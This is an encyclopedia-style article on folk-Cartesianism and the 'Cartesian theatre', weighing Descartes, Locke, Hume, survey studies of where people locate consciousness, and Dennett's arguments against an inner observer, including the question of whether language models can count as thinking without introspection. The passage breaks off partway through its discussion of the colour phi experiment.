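# Folk-Cartesianism: the inner theatre picture of the mind, and whether thinking requires introspection

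## What the inner theatre picture claims

Folk-Cartesianism is the everyday picture of the mind as an inner observer that sees its own experiences and reasoning directly and with certainty. It is named after René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, although he did not hold all of it. Philosophers more often call it the "Cartesian theatre", a phrase the American philosopher Daniel Dennett coined to attack it. People disagree about whether anything in the mind or brain resembles an audience in front of a stage, and about whether a being must be able to observe its own reasoning to count as thinking.

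The inner theatre picture hardly seems like a theory to someone who has never questioned it. A woman stands at a window and looks at a wet street. She hears a bus, remembers that her umbrella is at the office, and decides to wait ten minutes. The street, the noise, the memory and the decision all seem to appear in one place, in front of her. If a friend asks what she was thinking, she can answer at once. She can also say why she is waiting, and her explanation feels to her like a report of a decision she witnessed.

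The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that most philosophers accept that people can learn about their own minds in a way that no one else can. The theatre picture explains this by saying that each person is the only spectator of her own mind. That would also explain why her experience seems unified, and why she needs no evidence before she answers questions about what she is thinking or feeling. Critics reject the inner spectator, but they still need to explain why she can answer so easily.

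### Masley's definition

The present label comes from a pair of essays about artificial intelligence. Andy Masley, in *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, uses it for a cluster of beliefs that he thinks people absorb from the surrounding culture, mostly without reading Descartes. He adds that the cluster need not match what Cartesian philosophers believe. It consists of three intuitions:

- A unified self stands above the mind's processes and observes them.
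- People know their own inner experience with complete certainty.
- All knowledge rests on first-person experience.

Masley compares the observing self to a silent spectator watching a film. This spectator can supposedly also watch the thinking itself, as if reading an argument step by step on paper or watching a row of dominoes fall. The intuition about knowledge extends to language. On this view, a person understands "blue" or "tree" only because she has experienced blue things and trees, so anything without an inner spectator can imitate knowledge but never have it. Masley rejects all three intuitions and argues mainly against the conclusion that machines cannot know anything.

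The film and the dominoes represent different things. A seat in the theatre would show the woman at the window her street and her bus, but not how her mind turned light into the sight of a street or how a memory led to a decision. In the second part of *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, Masley accordingly divides the intuition about certainty into two beliefs. The first is about experience. She may mistake a fake sheep for a real one, but supposedly she cannot be wrong that her experience now includes white puffiness against green. The second is that she can clearly observe what her mind is doing.

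The idea of certainty about experience conflates two claims. Philosophers call a judgment infallible if it cannot be false when someone makes it, and they call a state self-intimating if nobody can be in it without judging that they are. Picturing the mind as a brightly lit screen suggests both, since whatever appears on the screen is really there and everything there is visible. Masley asks readers what shape their visual field is. It has an irregular outline, with a central region that both eyes see and areas at the sides that only one eye sees, and he doubts that many people could pick it out from a set of shapes. Someone who has no idea what shape it is hasn't made a false judgment, but she has failed to notice something about an experience she has had all her life. This counts against self-intimation but not against infallibility.

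Masley calls the cluster "incredibly common" but cites no survey. The definition also comes from an opponent of the view, and it leans towards the extreme by referring to *complete* certainty and *all* knowledge. Many people who recognise themselves in the picture would presumably accept a milder version, and an argument against complete certainty may not rule out ordinary reliability.

### Observer, access and requirement

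The evidence is easier to weigh if the picture is divided slightly differently, into three claims. The **observer claim** is that thinking involves an inner self that watches thoughts and perceptions, which is nearly the same as Masley's first intuition. The **access claim** is that people observe their own thoughts and reasoning directly and reliably. It replaces the "complete certainty" of his second intuition with reliability, so that one mistake does not refute it. The **requirement claim** is that nothing counts as thinking or reasoning unless the thinker has such access to it.

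The requirement claim does not appear on Masley's list. The third intuition is the closest to it, but it concerns knowledge, and a being might think a great deal while knowing very little. Masley addresses the requirement claim in his second essay, as a common complaint about language models, the programs behind chatbots. The complaint is that these programs only pass information forward and never look back at what they have done, so they cannot introspect, and what they do is pattern recognition and not "true thought".

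Many people hold all three claims at once, but the claims can be held separately. One reader who commented on Masley's second essay agreed with most of it and still pictured consciousness as an "(imperfect) observer" in front of a movie screen. This reader accepted the observer claim but not the access claim, since an imperfect observer may not see the screen clearly.

Others have kept the idea that we have access to our own minds but dropped the inner observer. The philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", in which one brain process registers another without a separate observer. Armstrong thought the scan could go wrong, but philosophers who favour accounts of this kind usually regard it as reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Hume among those who followed Descartes in treating some judgments about one's own mind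 as infallible, yet Hume reported that when he looked inward he found only perceptions and never a self that had them.

A version of the claim that thinking requires introspection can also be held without the inner theatre picture. Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher, denied that introspection is a kind of inner perception, but argued that any rational creature with beliefs and the concept of belief must have some introspective access to its beliefs. A creature without this access would sometimes have good evidence that it was raining and also, from its own misleading behaviour, good evidence that it did not believe so. If it then said "it's raining but I don't believe that it's raining", it would show that it had no proper grasp of belief. If it reliably avoided such remarks, nothing would distinguish it from an ordinary person who knows what she believes. Tyler Burge similarly argued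 that critical reasoning, in which people review their own beliefs and commitments, requires knowing what those are. Both arguments tie rationality to self-knowledge without relying on the theatre picture, but neither establishes the full claim, since both concern attitudes such as belief and Burge's covers only reflective reasoning.

One can even accept the requirement claim and deny the access claim. A sceptic could hold that reasoning demands a clear view of one's own steps, that people seldom have one, and that people therefore seldom reason. Few would want to say this, but it is consistent. So experiments in which people misdescribe their own reasoning count directly against the access claim, but they count against the requirement claim only if we also assume that those people were still reasoning.

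### Thought, introspection and two senses of "conscious"

A thought, as the term is used here, is a mental state whose content a "that" clause can express, such as the thought that the bus is late. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes thinking as a sequence of thoughts, each a fairly stable state, with stretches of processing in between. Reasoning is thinking in which some thoughts lead to another that they support or seem to support. This definition leaves open whether the thinker has to notice the support, which is a large part of what the requirement claim is about.

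Introspection is whatever process gives a thinker information about its own current mental states. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers broadly agree that it concerns the mind and not the outside world, that it reaches only one's own mind, and that it covers only the present or the very recent past. They disagree about whether it must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that already existed, and whether it takes special effort. In the theatre picture, introspection is direct and detects an existing state, because a spectator looks directly at something already on the screen. The picture also implies that introspection reaches everything mental. No major contemporary philosopher thinks this, and the early stages of vision are a standard example of what introspection misses.

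"Conscious" is a more difficult term. Block (1995) argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that it covers several different things. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, such as seeing red or feeling a toothache. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and to rationally control action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three, so that chimpanzees can count as having access-conscious states.

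To separate the two notions, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but could reason about it only from noon. For the reverse case, Block starts from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there. Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt these guesses at will. The fact that there is an X on the left just comes to this patient's mind, available for any use, with no visual experience of an X. No such patient seems to exist, and the case shows only that the two notions differ. Stevan Harnad doesn't think the distinction helps. In the blog post *Doing and Feeling*, he regrets having let Block's paper into the journal and blames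 it for three decades of confusion.

Access consciousness is not introspective access, though the word "access" can suggest that it is. Block adds a variation to the drill story in which the listener realises at noon that there is a noise and also that she has been *hearing* it. She has a thought about her own mind only in this variation. Block treats such self-monitoring as a further notion, and notes that an ordinary laptop can scan its own internal states without anyone calling it conscious. Access consciousness is therefore not enough to meet the condition in the requirement claim, since a person can use one access-conscious premise after another with no thought about her own thinking.

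### Adding 17 and 25

Someone who claims access to her own reasoning might mean that she knows what she is thinking, the steps that led her there, or what caused those steps. A simple sum shows how much these can differ. An adult adding 17 and 25 in her head might think, "Seven and five, twelve; two, carry the one; one and two and one, four; forty-two."

| Access to | What appears in awareness | What does not |
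|---|---|---|
| What she is thinking | The two numbers, "twelve", the carried one, "forty-two" | How the sounds or marks became numbers |
| The steps | Adding the units, carrying, adding the tens | How "twelve" came from seven and five; how the one stayed available in the meantime |
| The causes of the steps | Perhaps "that's how I learned it at school" | Why this method came to mind and not 20 + 25 − 3 |

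Psychologists Ericsson and Simon collect records of thinking by asking participants to say their thoughts aloud as they work. They recommend multiplying 24 by 36 as a warm-up, which produces fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". Anyone who knows long multiplication can fill the gaps: six fours are 24, so carry the two; six twos plus two make fourteen; that gives 144, and thirty times 24 is 720. The fragments are good evidence of the order in which the thoughts occurred, but Ericsson and Simon call such records relatively incomplete. They also find that asking people to *explain* their thinking often changes it, because people produce extra thoughts for the listener's benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the image of a spectator who observes thoughts without disturbing them.

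Most adults would say they just know a single step such as one plus two, without working it out, and psychologists long agreed that adults look up such sums in memory. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, timed 91 adults on sums with numbers from 1 to 4. Answer times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, which suggested to them a very fast hidden count along something like a number line. Other researchers defended the memory explanation, and Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that these critics had reached some of their conclusions by leaving out relevant problems. The dispute applies to adding the one and the two in the tens column of 17 + 25, but the timing study did not test numbers as large as the seven and five in the ones column.

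Asking people will not settle whether they retrieve small sums from memory or count very quickly. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) notes that most children over ten report retrieving small sums without counting. But they would report the same thing if their counting had become fast enough. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) ask in their subtitle why people mistake counting for retrieval. People who say "I just knew" may well be right, but they can't tell by introspection.

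People have even less access to the causes of their thoughts. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants saw a pair such as 4 + 3, then a single digit, and had to decide only whether that digit had been in the pair. They took longer to reject 7 than 9, evidently because the pair had activated its sum, which the task didn't require, and the sum interfered. So when the woman thinks "twelve" while working out 17 + 25, her decision to add the units may be only part of the cause. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, make the general point that practice leaves people few or no intermediate states to report, and that they may have no access to the reasons for their actions.

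A defender of the access claim could fairly reply that looking up a sum, or counting very fast, is machinery and not reasoning. On this view, the reasoning is the sequence of thoughts, which the woman can report. Ericsson and Simon's position gives this some support, since they hold that people can report what they were attending to. But the reply narrows the access claim to the thoughts and their order, and gives up most of what led from one thought to the next. That hardly matters for a sum, because she can check 42 on paper, but she has no such check when she tells her friend why she is waiting for the rain to stop.

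## Descartes, Locke and what people believe today

The inner theatre picture remains just as convincing to the woman at the window even though she can't tell by looking inward how she got from seven and five to twelve, and may be wrong about why she is waiting. She sees the street and hears the bus as parts of one scene. She hears the noise, then remembers the umbrella, then makes her decision. All of it seems present to her and to nobody else. She can imagine that the street is a dream or a film set, but she can't seriously doubt that she now *seems* to see a wet street.

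People who hold the picture can fairly say that they start from these facts, not from a theory. The impossibility of doubt has influenced philosophy the most, because Descartes made it his starting point.

### Descartes's definition of thought

In *Principles of Philosophy* (2008), a 1644 book that Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English, Descartes begins by setting aside everything he can doubt. He can suppose that there is no God and no physical world, and that he has no hands or feet, but not that he is nothing while he is having these thoughts. He then asks what he is, and finds that thought is the only property he can still ascribe to himself.

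Descartes defines thought as anything that goes on inside us that we are aware of, and the awareness is what makes it thought. This includes understanding, willing, imagining and sensory awareness. "I am walking, therefore I exist" is a poor inference if "walking" means moving his legs, since he might be asleep in bed. It is sound if "walking" means the sense of walking, which he has even in a dream. Descartes concludes that we know our minds better than we know any physical thing. If a woman believes there is a street in front of her because she sees it, she could be wrong about the street, but her belief still shows that she has a mind.

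This argument gives her good reason to be certain that she exists and that she seems to see a street, but it doesn't tell her what kind of thing she is. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made this point in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Hobbes, Descartes and Arnauld, 2006), another of Bennett's modernised editions. Hobbes agreed that whatever thinks must exist, but added that it might be a body. Descartes replied that he had left this open until a later stage of his argument. He also told another critic, the French theologian Antoine Arnauld, that he might have much within himself that he was not yet aware of.

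Descartes's view of reasoning was more careful than the everyday picture. In the *Principles* he says that a proof completely convinces us while we attend to its premises. Once our attention moves elsewhere, doubt can return, and he thinks only knowledge of God can remove it for good. This claim is about someone working slowly through a geometrical proof, so it gives little support to the idea that people can see the reasoning behind an ordinary decision, such as waiting for the rain to stop.

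### Arnauld's infant

Arnauld objected to Descartes's view that the mind contains nothing that it is unaware of. He pointed out that an infant in the womb has the power of thought but isn't aware of it. Descartes answered that he meant the mind's operations, not its powers. We become aware of a power when we try to use it, but "we can't have any thought that we aren't aware of" at the moment we have it. He was therefore sure that the infant's mind thinks from the start and is aware of its thoughts, but later forgets them because they leave no trace in memory.

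The distinction between powers and operations is reasonable. A woman who speaks Portuguese needn't be aware of her Portuguese while thinking about the rain. The appeal to forgetting is less satisfying, because no evidence could then count against the claim. Whenever someone proposes a thought that its thinker did not notice, Descartes can answer that she noticed it and forgot.

It also matters whether Descartes is reporting a discovery or defining the word "thought". If "thought" means what we are aware of, then unnoticed thoughts are impossible by definition, as married bachelors are. But something in the mind might still play the same role as a thought without anyone noticing it, and we would just need another name for it. Descartes calls his view self-evident, which does not settle whether it is a discovery or a definition.

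Descartes's view resembles the requirement claim, which holds that nothing counts as thinking or reasoning without introspective access. But he requires only that a thinker be aware of each thought. Someone could be aware of "seven and five" and then of "twelve" without being aware of how she got from one to the other.

Hobbes objected that nobody can know that she knows, because we could then ask how she knows that she knows that she knows, and so on without end. Descartes barely answered this, but elsewhere in the exchange he says that when he wants or fears something, he *simultaneously* perceives that he wants or fears it. This suggests that the awareness comes with the want or fear, without a second act of looking. That would stop the regress, but it would also remove the need for a spectator in the inner theatre.

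### A meeting place without inner eyes

Descartes came closest to describing a theatre when he wrote about the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*, he called the pineal gland, a tiny organ near the brain's centre, the principal seat of the soul and the place where all our thoughts are formed. Our eyes, ears and hands come in pairs, and he believed that every part of the brain except this gland did too. Yet we often have a single thought about a single object. He argued in *Passions of the Soul* that the two impressions from a pair of organs must therefore come together before they reach the soul, or they would present it with two objects. He thought that only the gland could be the meeting place.

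In the *Optics* (translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*), Descartes rejects a central part of the theatre picture. He says that a picture of the scene forms at the back of the eye and passes into the brain, where it still somewhat resembles the scene. But we don't see by means of this resemblance, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". The movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul, and nature has arranged for them to cause the soul's sensations. He uses this to explain why a blow to the eye makes people see sparks in the dark, why we see things the right way up although the image in the eye is upside down, and why we see circles although the image usually contains ovals.

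The *Optics* even weakens Descartes's argument for the gland. A blind man who touches one object with both hands doesn't judge that there are two. In the same way, Descartes says, two eyes directed at one place make us see one thing, even though each eye has its own picture. So seeing a single object does not require a single image. He could answer that the movements from both eyes must still meet before they reach the soul, but that requirement comes from his belief that the soul touches the body at one point, not from the experience of seeing one object.

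In the same work, Descartes says that judging distance by looking with one eye from two positions involves "a kind of reasoning" like that of surveyors who measure from two vantage points. Few people who judge distance this way could report any geometry. Descartes might say that they are aware of the act, which he calls very simple, but not of the calculation inside it. Even then, his account of vision includes reasoning whose steps are hidden from the person doing it.

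Descartes therefore accepted three parts of the theatre picture: a single point of arrival, a soul that sees (he insists that it is the soul "and not the eye"), and constant awareness of one's own thoughts. But he rejected the idea that seeing consists in looking at an inner picture. Cartesian materialism, Dennett's main target, keeps the point of arrival but not the soul.

### Locke's perceiving and Hume's theatre

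Later in the seventeenth century, John Locke defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness*). He also held that nobody can perceive anything without perceiving that he perceives it. The encyclopedia describes his position as similar to Descartes's but slightly more qualified. Locke held that a man cannot think, asleep or awake, without being aware of thinking, but he did not conclude that a sleeping man has no soul because the man is unaware of it. Locke could therefore say that thinking sometimes stops, whereas Descartes had to suppose that infants and deep sleepers think and then forget.

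"Perceiving that one perceives" is ambiguous, and whether Hobbes's regress arises depends on which meaning is intended. If the woman hears the bus and then has a second perception, of her hearing, Locke's rule requires a third perception of the second, and so on. The regress doesn't arise if her awareness is part of hearing the bus. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the two-perception reading make much the same complaint about the Cartesians, Spinoza, Leibniz and Locke, that consciousness may involve some sort of reflection but not a separate perception. On the critics' reading, Locke comes no closer than Descartes to an inner observer. Both still treated awareness as essential to thought. Descartes's followers made consciousness what the encyclopedia's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* calls the "mark of the mental", and Leibniz disagreed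 with them.

The theatre image comes from David Hume. In a passage of his *Treatise* reproduced by Hume Texts Online, he calls the mind "a kind of theatre" in which perceptions appear one after another, pass, return and mingle. He then warns that "the comparison of the theatre must not mislead us." He explains that the mind consists only of these perceptions, and that we have no idea where the scenes appear or what that place is made of. *The theatre of the mind*, a textbook chapter, sets this passage beside Plato's cave, where prisoners watch shadows and take them for reality. The prisoners are an audience, whereas Hume's theatre has a performance without an audience or a building.

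Hume thought people would go on believing in a lasting self despite this. As Mattey explains in notes on the *Treatise*, Hume thought we have a strong natural tendency to treat successive perceptions as one continuing thing, and to suppose that we ourselves exist without change or interruption. No one tested a version of this psychological claim on the public for more than two centuries.

### Colouring in the brain

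The neurologist Antonio Damasio wrote in 1992 that the Cartesian theatre was certainly the common-sense view of people who are neither scientists nor philosophers. Forstmann and Burgmer tested this in *The Cartesian Folk Theater* (2021), which reports six studies with 2,057 American and British participants. They defined the belief as the view that consciousness happens in one confined area of the brain, and at least partly after the brain has finished processing information. They deliberately left the question of an inner observer out of the definition.

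In Study 1a, 401 people used a digital brush to colour an outline of a brain seen from the side. They first marked the area or areas that contribute to controlling movement, and then those that contribute to their consciousness. They could colour as many patches as they liked, or fill the whole brain with one click. On average they coloured 26% of the brain for consciousness, mostly towards the front, and 18% for movement, further back and lower down. When marking consciousness, 92.4% of them coloured a single connected patch.

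That figure looks like strong support for Damasio until one sees the result for movement, where 89.4% also coloured a single patch. The difference was not statistically significant. Two later studies produced the same pattern with other comparisons. (The *p* value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.)

| Participants marked | One patch | Comparison | One patch | *p* |
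|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness (Study 1a) | 92.4% | Control of movement | 89.4% | 0.170 |
| Conscious thinking (Study 2) | 88.9% | Unconscious thinking | 86.9% | 0.451 |
| Conscious experience of a sense (Study 3) | 91.9% | Processing of the same sense | 91.4% | 0.900 |

Each participant made both drawings, but the tests appear to treat them as the work of different people, so a paired test might have picked up smaller differences. Still, the gaps are at most three percentage points. Participants drew one patch for nearly everything the researchers asked about, including leg movement. Forstmann and Burgmer acknowledge this, and suggest that people may think of the brain as a set of parts with one job each. They also accept that their results don't show that a feeling of unified experience is what leads people to confine consciousness to one area. The single patches are therefore weak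 evidence that people believe in an inner theatre, since nobody supposes that people imagine one for leg movement.

Some of the other differences separate consciousness from the comparisons, but not all of them fit the inner theatre picture. In Study 2, participants placed conscious thinking at the front of the brain and unconscious thinking at the back. They also drew unconscious thinking as more compact, with an average distance between coloured points of 58 pixels, against 65 for conscious thinking. Someone who believed in a small central stage surrounded by unconscious machinery should have drawn conscious thinking as more compact.

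Study 3 fits the theatre picture better. Participants gave conscious experience a smaller area of the brain than the processing of sensory information (10% against 14%), and they put both in roughly the same region. When the researchers looked at each sense separately, experience took up a smaller area than processing for hearing and touch, and the difference for smell fell just short of significance. They found no significant difference for sight (*p* = 0.930), which fits the theatre picture less well because the inner screen is mainly a picture of seeing.

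Study 1b asked people why they had chosen their area. This time 377 participants started with a fully coloured brain and erased what they didn't want, and 82.4% left a single patch. About half said their main reason was a vague feeling that consciousness happens there, though they didn't know why. The answer closest to an inner observer was "It subjectively feels like this is where 'I' am in my head". At most 15% chose it, since that was the total for its group of three reasons. The researchers excluded another 51 people who admitted to answering the consciousness question at random. This suggests that many participants had no settled view and came up with an answer on the spot.

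The researchers also conclude that knowledge of the brain made no difference. But participants averaged six correct answers on a quiz of eleven true-or-false questions, where guessing would average five and a half, so few of them may have known enough for an effect to show. Those who said they had relied on what they knew did attribute consciousness to more of the brain.

### Before, during or after

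The timing studies test whether people think of consciousness as the final stage of processing. In Study 4, 258 participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements such as that the brain must analyse a stimulus before we can experience it. They averaged 4.26 for consciousness coming after processing and 4.43 for its happening in a specific place. Both averages were reliably but slightly above the midpoint of 4, and the two beliefs were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.18).

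In Study 5, 198 participants set the start and end of two bars, one for the brain's computation and one for the experience of seeing a tree. The bars lay on lines 800 pixels long and were initially aligned. On average, participants made the experience start 24 pixels after the computation started and end 33 pixels after it ended. Going by these averages, the experience overlapped with the computation for almost nine-tenths of its length.

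Forstmann and Burgmer take the late ending as support for the theatre. But a finish line implies that experience begins only once computation is over, and they admit that participants did not answer this way. They suggest that the aligned starting position may have encouraged overlap. This is plausible, and a version with the bars in random positions would help to show how much it did so. People seem to think that experience lags slightly behind processing, but someone who believed that the processing itself *was* the experience, and that the feeling fades slowly, could have given similar answers.

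The two psychologists conclude that Damasio's claim "seems to hold true", at least for the population they studied. Their data support a weaker claim, that many people will mark a frontal area for consciousness when asked to, and that on average they place experience slightly late. The study's design does not test the observer claim, because a participant could colour the same patch whether she imagined a spectator inside it, a soul connected to it or only active tissue.

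### Where people feel they are

Forstmann and Burgmer review several older studies of where people locate the *self*, which bear more directly on the idea of an inner observer. Bertossa and colleagues (2008) interviewed people about the location of the "I-that-perceives", and 83% placed it at a precise point inside the head, behind the eyes. Both blind and sighted participants did so. Limanowski and Hecht (2011) had participants mark the location of the self on silhouettes with crosshairs. They tended to choose the brain and the heart for human figures but only the brain for abstract creatures. When asked directly, 72% said that the self has a single location in the body.

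Indirect methods give broadly similar results. Starmans and Bloom (2012) found that children and adults judged an object to be closest to a person when it was in front of her eyes, and this held even for an alien whose eyes were not in its head. Alsmith and Longo (2014) asked a small group of people to tilt a rod until it pointed at "them". Most chose the upper face, but some chose the chest.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When Anglin (2014) asked participants where the *mind* is, 97% said the head or brain, but when she asked about the *self*, roughly a quarter said the head, a quarter the chest and a quarter that it had no location. Participants in many of these studies were also told to pick one place, as Forstmann and Burgmer point out, so anyone who thought there were several could hardly have said so.

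The feeling of being behind the eyes may still be real and widespread, but explaining it doesn't require an inner observer. The woman's view of the street has a geometrical centre between her eyes, because that is the position from which nearer things hide further ones. A camera's picture also has such a centre, without an observer inside the camera. Blind people's answers show that sight can't be the whole explanation, although their ears also give them a centre in the head. Saying that you feel located at a point is also different from saying that you watch your thoughts from it.

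### Graziano's explanation

Forstmann and Burgmer mention several possible reasons why many people may find the theatre natural: the felt stream of experience, the habit of speaking of the mind as one thing, a tendency to separate minds from bodies, and half-remembered facts about the brain. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) propose a mechanism called the attention schema theory.

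The brain receives far more information than it can use, so signals compete. The winning signal, say the one for the approaching bus, becomes available to the systems for speech, movement, decision and memory, which is attention at its strongest. Graziano and colleagues argue that the brain also builds a model of this process because it helps to predict what oneself and other people will do. The model is simplified, like a city map that shows streets as coloured lines. It leaves out neurons and competing signals, and depicts a mind that somehow takes hold of things by experiencing them. The woman relies on this model when she describes her mind, so she reports an inner experience of the bus rather than a competition among signals.

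They support this by arguing that a brain can't make a claim unless it contains the information behind it, and that this information may be wrong. As evidence that our models of minds are wrong, they point to the beliefs, found in many cultures, that minds are a sort of fluid that can leave the body and that minds can push on things directly. They also cite experiments from their own laboratory in which people who denied that anything flows out of the eyes still behaved slightly as if it did. They group the belief in a non-physical inner experience with these ghostly beliefs.

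Only some of the beliefs in this family have failed tests. Investigators from Benjamin Franklin onwards, who tested Mesmer's animal magnetism, looked for mental forces outside the body and didn't find them. Graziano and colleagues concede that the belief in subjective experience is difficult or impossible to test in this way, since it predicts no effect on an outside object. So the failure of the other beliefs is at most a reason to be suspicious of this one. The general argument also applies to true beliefs, such as the woman's belief that the street is wet, which depends on a simplified model in her brain too.

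## Dennett's argument against the inner theatre

An inner theatre could exist even if people believe in it only because their brains contain a simplified model of attention. Daniel Dennett argued that there isn't one, and that replacing Descartes's soul with a part of the brain doesn't help. He developed the argument with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne and presented it to general readers in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Their paper *Time and the observer* (1992) presents it to psychologists and neuroscientists.

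The argument's main target is Cartesian materialism, the view that a content becomes conscious by crossing a boundary in the brain. Few scientists claimed to hold this view. But Dennett (1993) says in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* that scientists who had stopped believing in the soul "have not discarded enough", because they still assumed that the brain must pass a stimulus into some central medium before anyone is conscious of it.

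Dennett has one argument against an observer in the brain and another against the boundary. The first is much older and simpler.

### The little person in the head

Suppose we explain how the woman at the window sees the street by saying that her brain displays a picture of it to an inner observer. Philosophers call this observer a homunculus, Latin for "little person". We then need to explain how the homunculus sees the picture. If it has a smaller picture and a smaller observer inside it, we face the same problem again, without end. If it can see without an inner picture, then perhaps the woman can too, and we never needed the homunculus.

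Dennett and Kinsbourne argue against the idea of a conscious subsystem in the brain that does all the jobs Descartes gave to the soul. Either its workings remain a mystery, or we explain them by dividing it into further subsystems, which would start to repeat work that the supposedly unconscious parts of the brain had already done.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett argued that homunculi cause trouble only when they have all the abilities they are meant to explain. A team of homunculi is harmless if each member can do less than the whole team, and if we can divide each member into a team of still simpler ones. In an example from the blog Conscious Entities, a visual homunculus receives a picture from the eyes and passes it to others that recognise only lines or only colours. A homunculus further down only reports whether a spot is white. A light sensor could do that, so the explanation ends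 with something that doesn't see.

The blog objects that these simple workers are more like boxes whose contents we plan to explain later than like little people. This is true, but it doesn't weaken Dennett's account, which requires the workers to become less and less like people.

Dennett later revised his view of the mind's simplest parts. In Edge's essay collection *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he describes neurons as competent agents that, unlike simple switches, struggle against one another for influence in the brain. But he also compares neurons to yeast cells and denies that they are conscious in any rich sense, so dividing the mind into simpler parts still ends without an inner observer.

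The regress is a strong objection to the observer claim, at least if the observer is supposed to explain how people see and understand. It is much weaker against Cartesian materialism. Someone could hold that contents become conscious when they reach a certain part of the brain, without an observer there to watch them. On this view, the woman as a whole sees the street, and the arrival of the signals makes her conscious of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne say only that positing a centre would "apparently" be the first step in a regress. Their case against a boundary with no observer depends on timing.

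### The missing finish line

Over long distances, it is easy to say when information reaches an observer. We see a distant firework before we hear it because light travels faster than sound. For this purpose we can treat the observer as a single point.

Sound takes about 30 milliseconds to travel ten metres, while light takes almost no time. But the brain processes sights more slowly than sounds. Ernst Pöppel, a German psychologist, found that people took 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to press a button in response to a sight than to a sound. When something happens about ten metres away, the two delays therefore roughly cancel, and its sight and sound become available in the brain at about the same time.

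Pöppel used the button press as a finish line. We naturally suppose that the experience happens earlier, somewhere between the ear or eye and the finger. If we knew exactly where, we could work out when, and vice versa, but we know neither. Nor can we say which of two signals arrived first in the brain until we choose a finish line, because the answer can differ from one area to another. Suppose that a bus flashes its lights and sounds its horn. To invent some figures, the flash might reach an area that controls eye movements after 60 milliseconds and an area that controls speech after 150, while the horn reaches them after 80 and 120. The flash would then arrive first at the area for eye movements but second at the area for speech.

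According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, the brain has no single point where all information arrives. Different parts respond to a stimulus's onset, shape, colour and movement at different times. They estimate that this spreads the observer's "point of view" over as much as several hundred milliseconds. Within that period, they say, we can't always sort events into those the observer has observed and those yet to be observed. Over longer periods we can, so their argument is compatible with the ordinary idea that the woman heard the bus before she decided to wait.

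The lack of a single meeting point in the brain rules out a literal stage, but something else could mark the moment a content becomes conscious, such as activity across the whole cortex passing some threshold. Dennett counts this view as Cartesian materialism too. Scotti (2017), in *Dennett against Cartesian Materialism*, quotes a broad definition from the philosopher William Seager, which covers any view on which some property of the brain fixes a person's conscious states and their order in time. Anatomy shows that "first to arrive" means nothing until someone chooses a destination, but it doesn't show that every choice would be arbitrary, so it can't refute a view this broad on its own.

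### Letters from New Orleans

Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that the order in which things seem to happen reveals the right finish line. Cartesian materialists might say that if the woman seems to see the flash before she hears the horn, then the flash must have reached the finish line first. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject this inference because the time at which the brain represents an event can differ from the time at which it represents the event as happening.

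Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate this with the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. Negotiators signed a peace treaty in Belgium, but the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days later because the news hadn't reached them. Dennett and Kinsbourne then imagine that the British commander in Calcutta learns of both events by letter, and hears of the battle five days before he hears of the treaty. The order of arrival would suggest that the battle came first, but he can tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty did.

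Dennett and Kinsbourne don't think that signals in the brain carry time stamps. They compare the way the brain works out timing to matching a soundtrack to a film by shifting the sound until each slam coincides with a closing door. An editor can do this without understanding the language, and can finish scene three before scene two. Similarly, the brain could work out the order of two events by comparing signals, without processing them in that order. It then doesn't need to replay the events in sequence.

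The brain also saves time by not waiting for signals to arrive together. A signal from the toe takes longer to reach the brain than one from the forehead. If the brain held back every signal from the forehead in case one was coming from the toe, people would react more slowly to everything that touched their faces.

The philosopher Hugh Mellor accepted that a perception of something square needn't be square, but thought time was an exception, because to see one event precede another we must see the one first. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that this is partly right. To tell whether a spot is moving left or right, some circuit in the visual system must register which position came first. But the brain can then send the result, "left to right", wherever it is useful and in any order, as long as it arrives in time to guide action. They cite experiments by Robert Efron in which people easily distinguished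 pairs of flashes, sounds or vibrations that differed only in order, at intervals too short for them to say which had come first. The brain evidently used the order without presenting it as a sequence that people could describe.

Ian Phillips defends a position closer to Mellor's. In *Experience and Time*, he argues that people can judge how their experience unfolds only by how its objects seem to unfold, and that anyone having an experience is in a position to know what kind it is. He concludes that the timing of experience can't differ systematically from the timing of its objects. Phillips could accept the letters as a description of signals in the brain and still deny that they describe experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne have shown that the brain can represent events out of order, but they also need to show that an experience has no timing of its own beyond the timing it represents.

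### A red spot that turns green

If two small spots light up in quick succession a short distance apart, people see one spot that moves, an effect psychologists call phi. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau ran the experiment in 1976. People reported that the spot began to move and then abruptly changed colour about halfway along its path.

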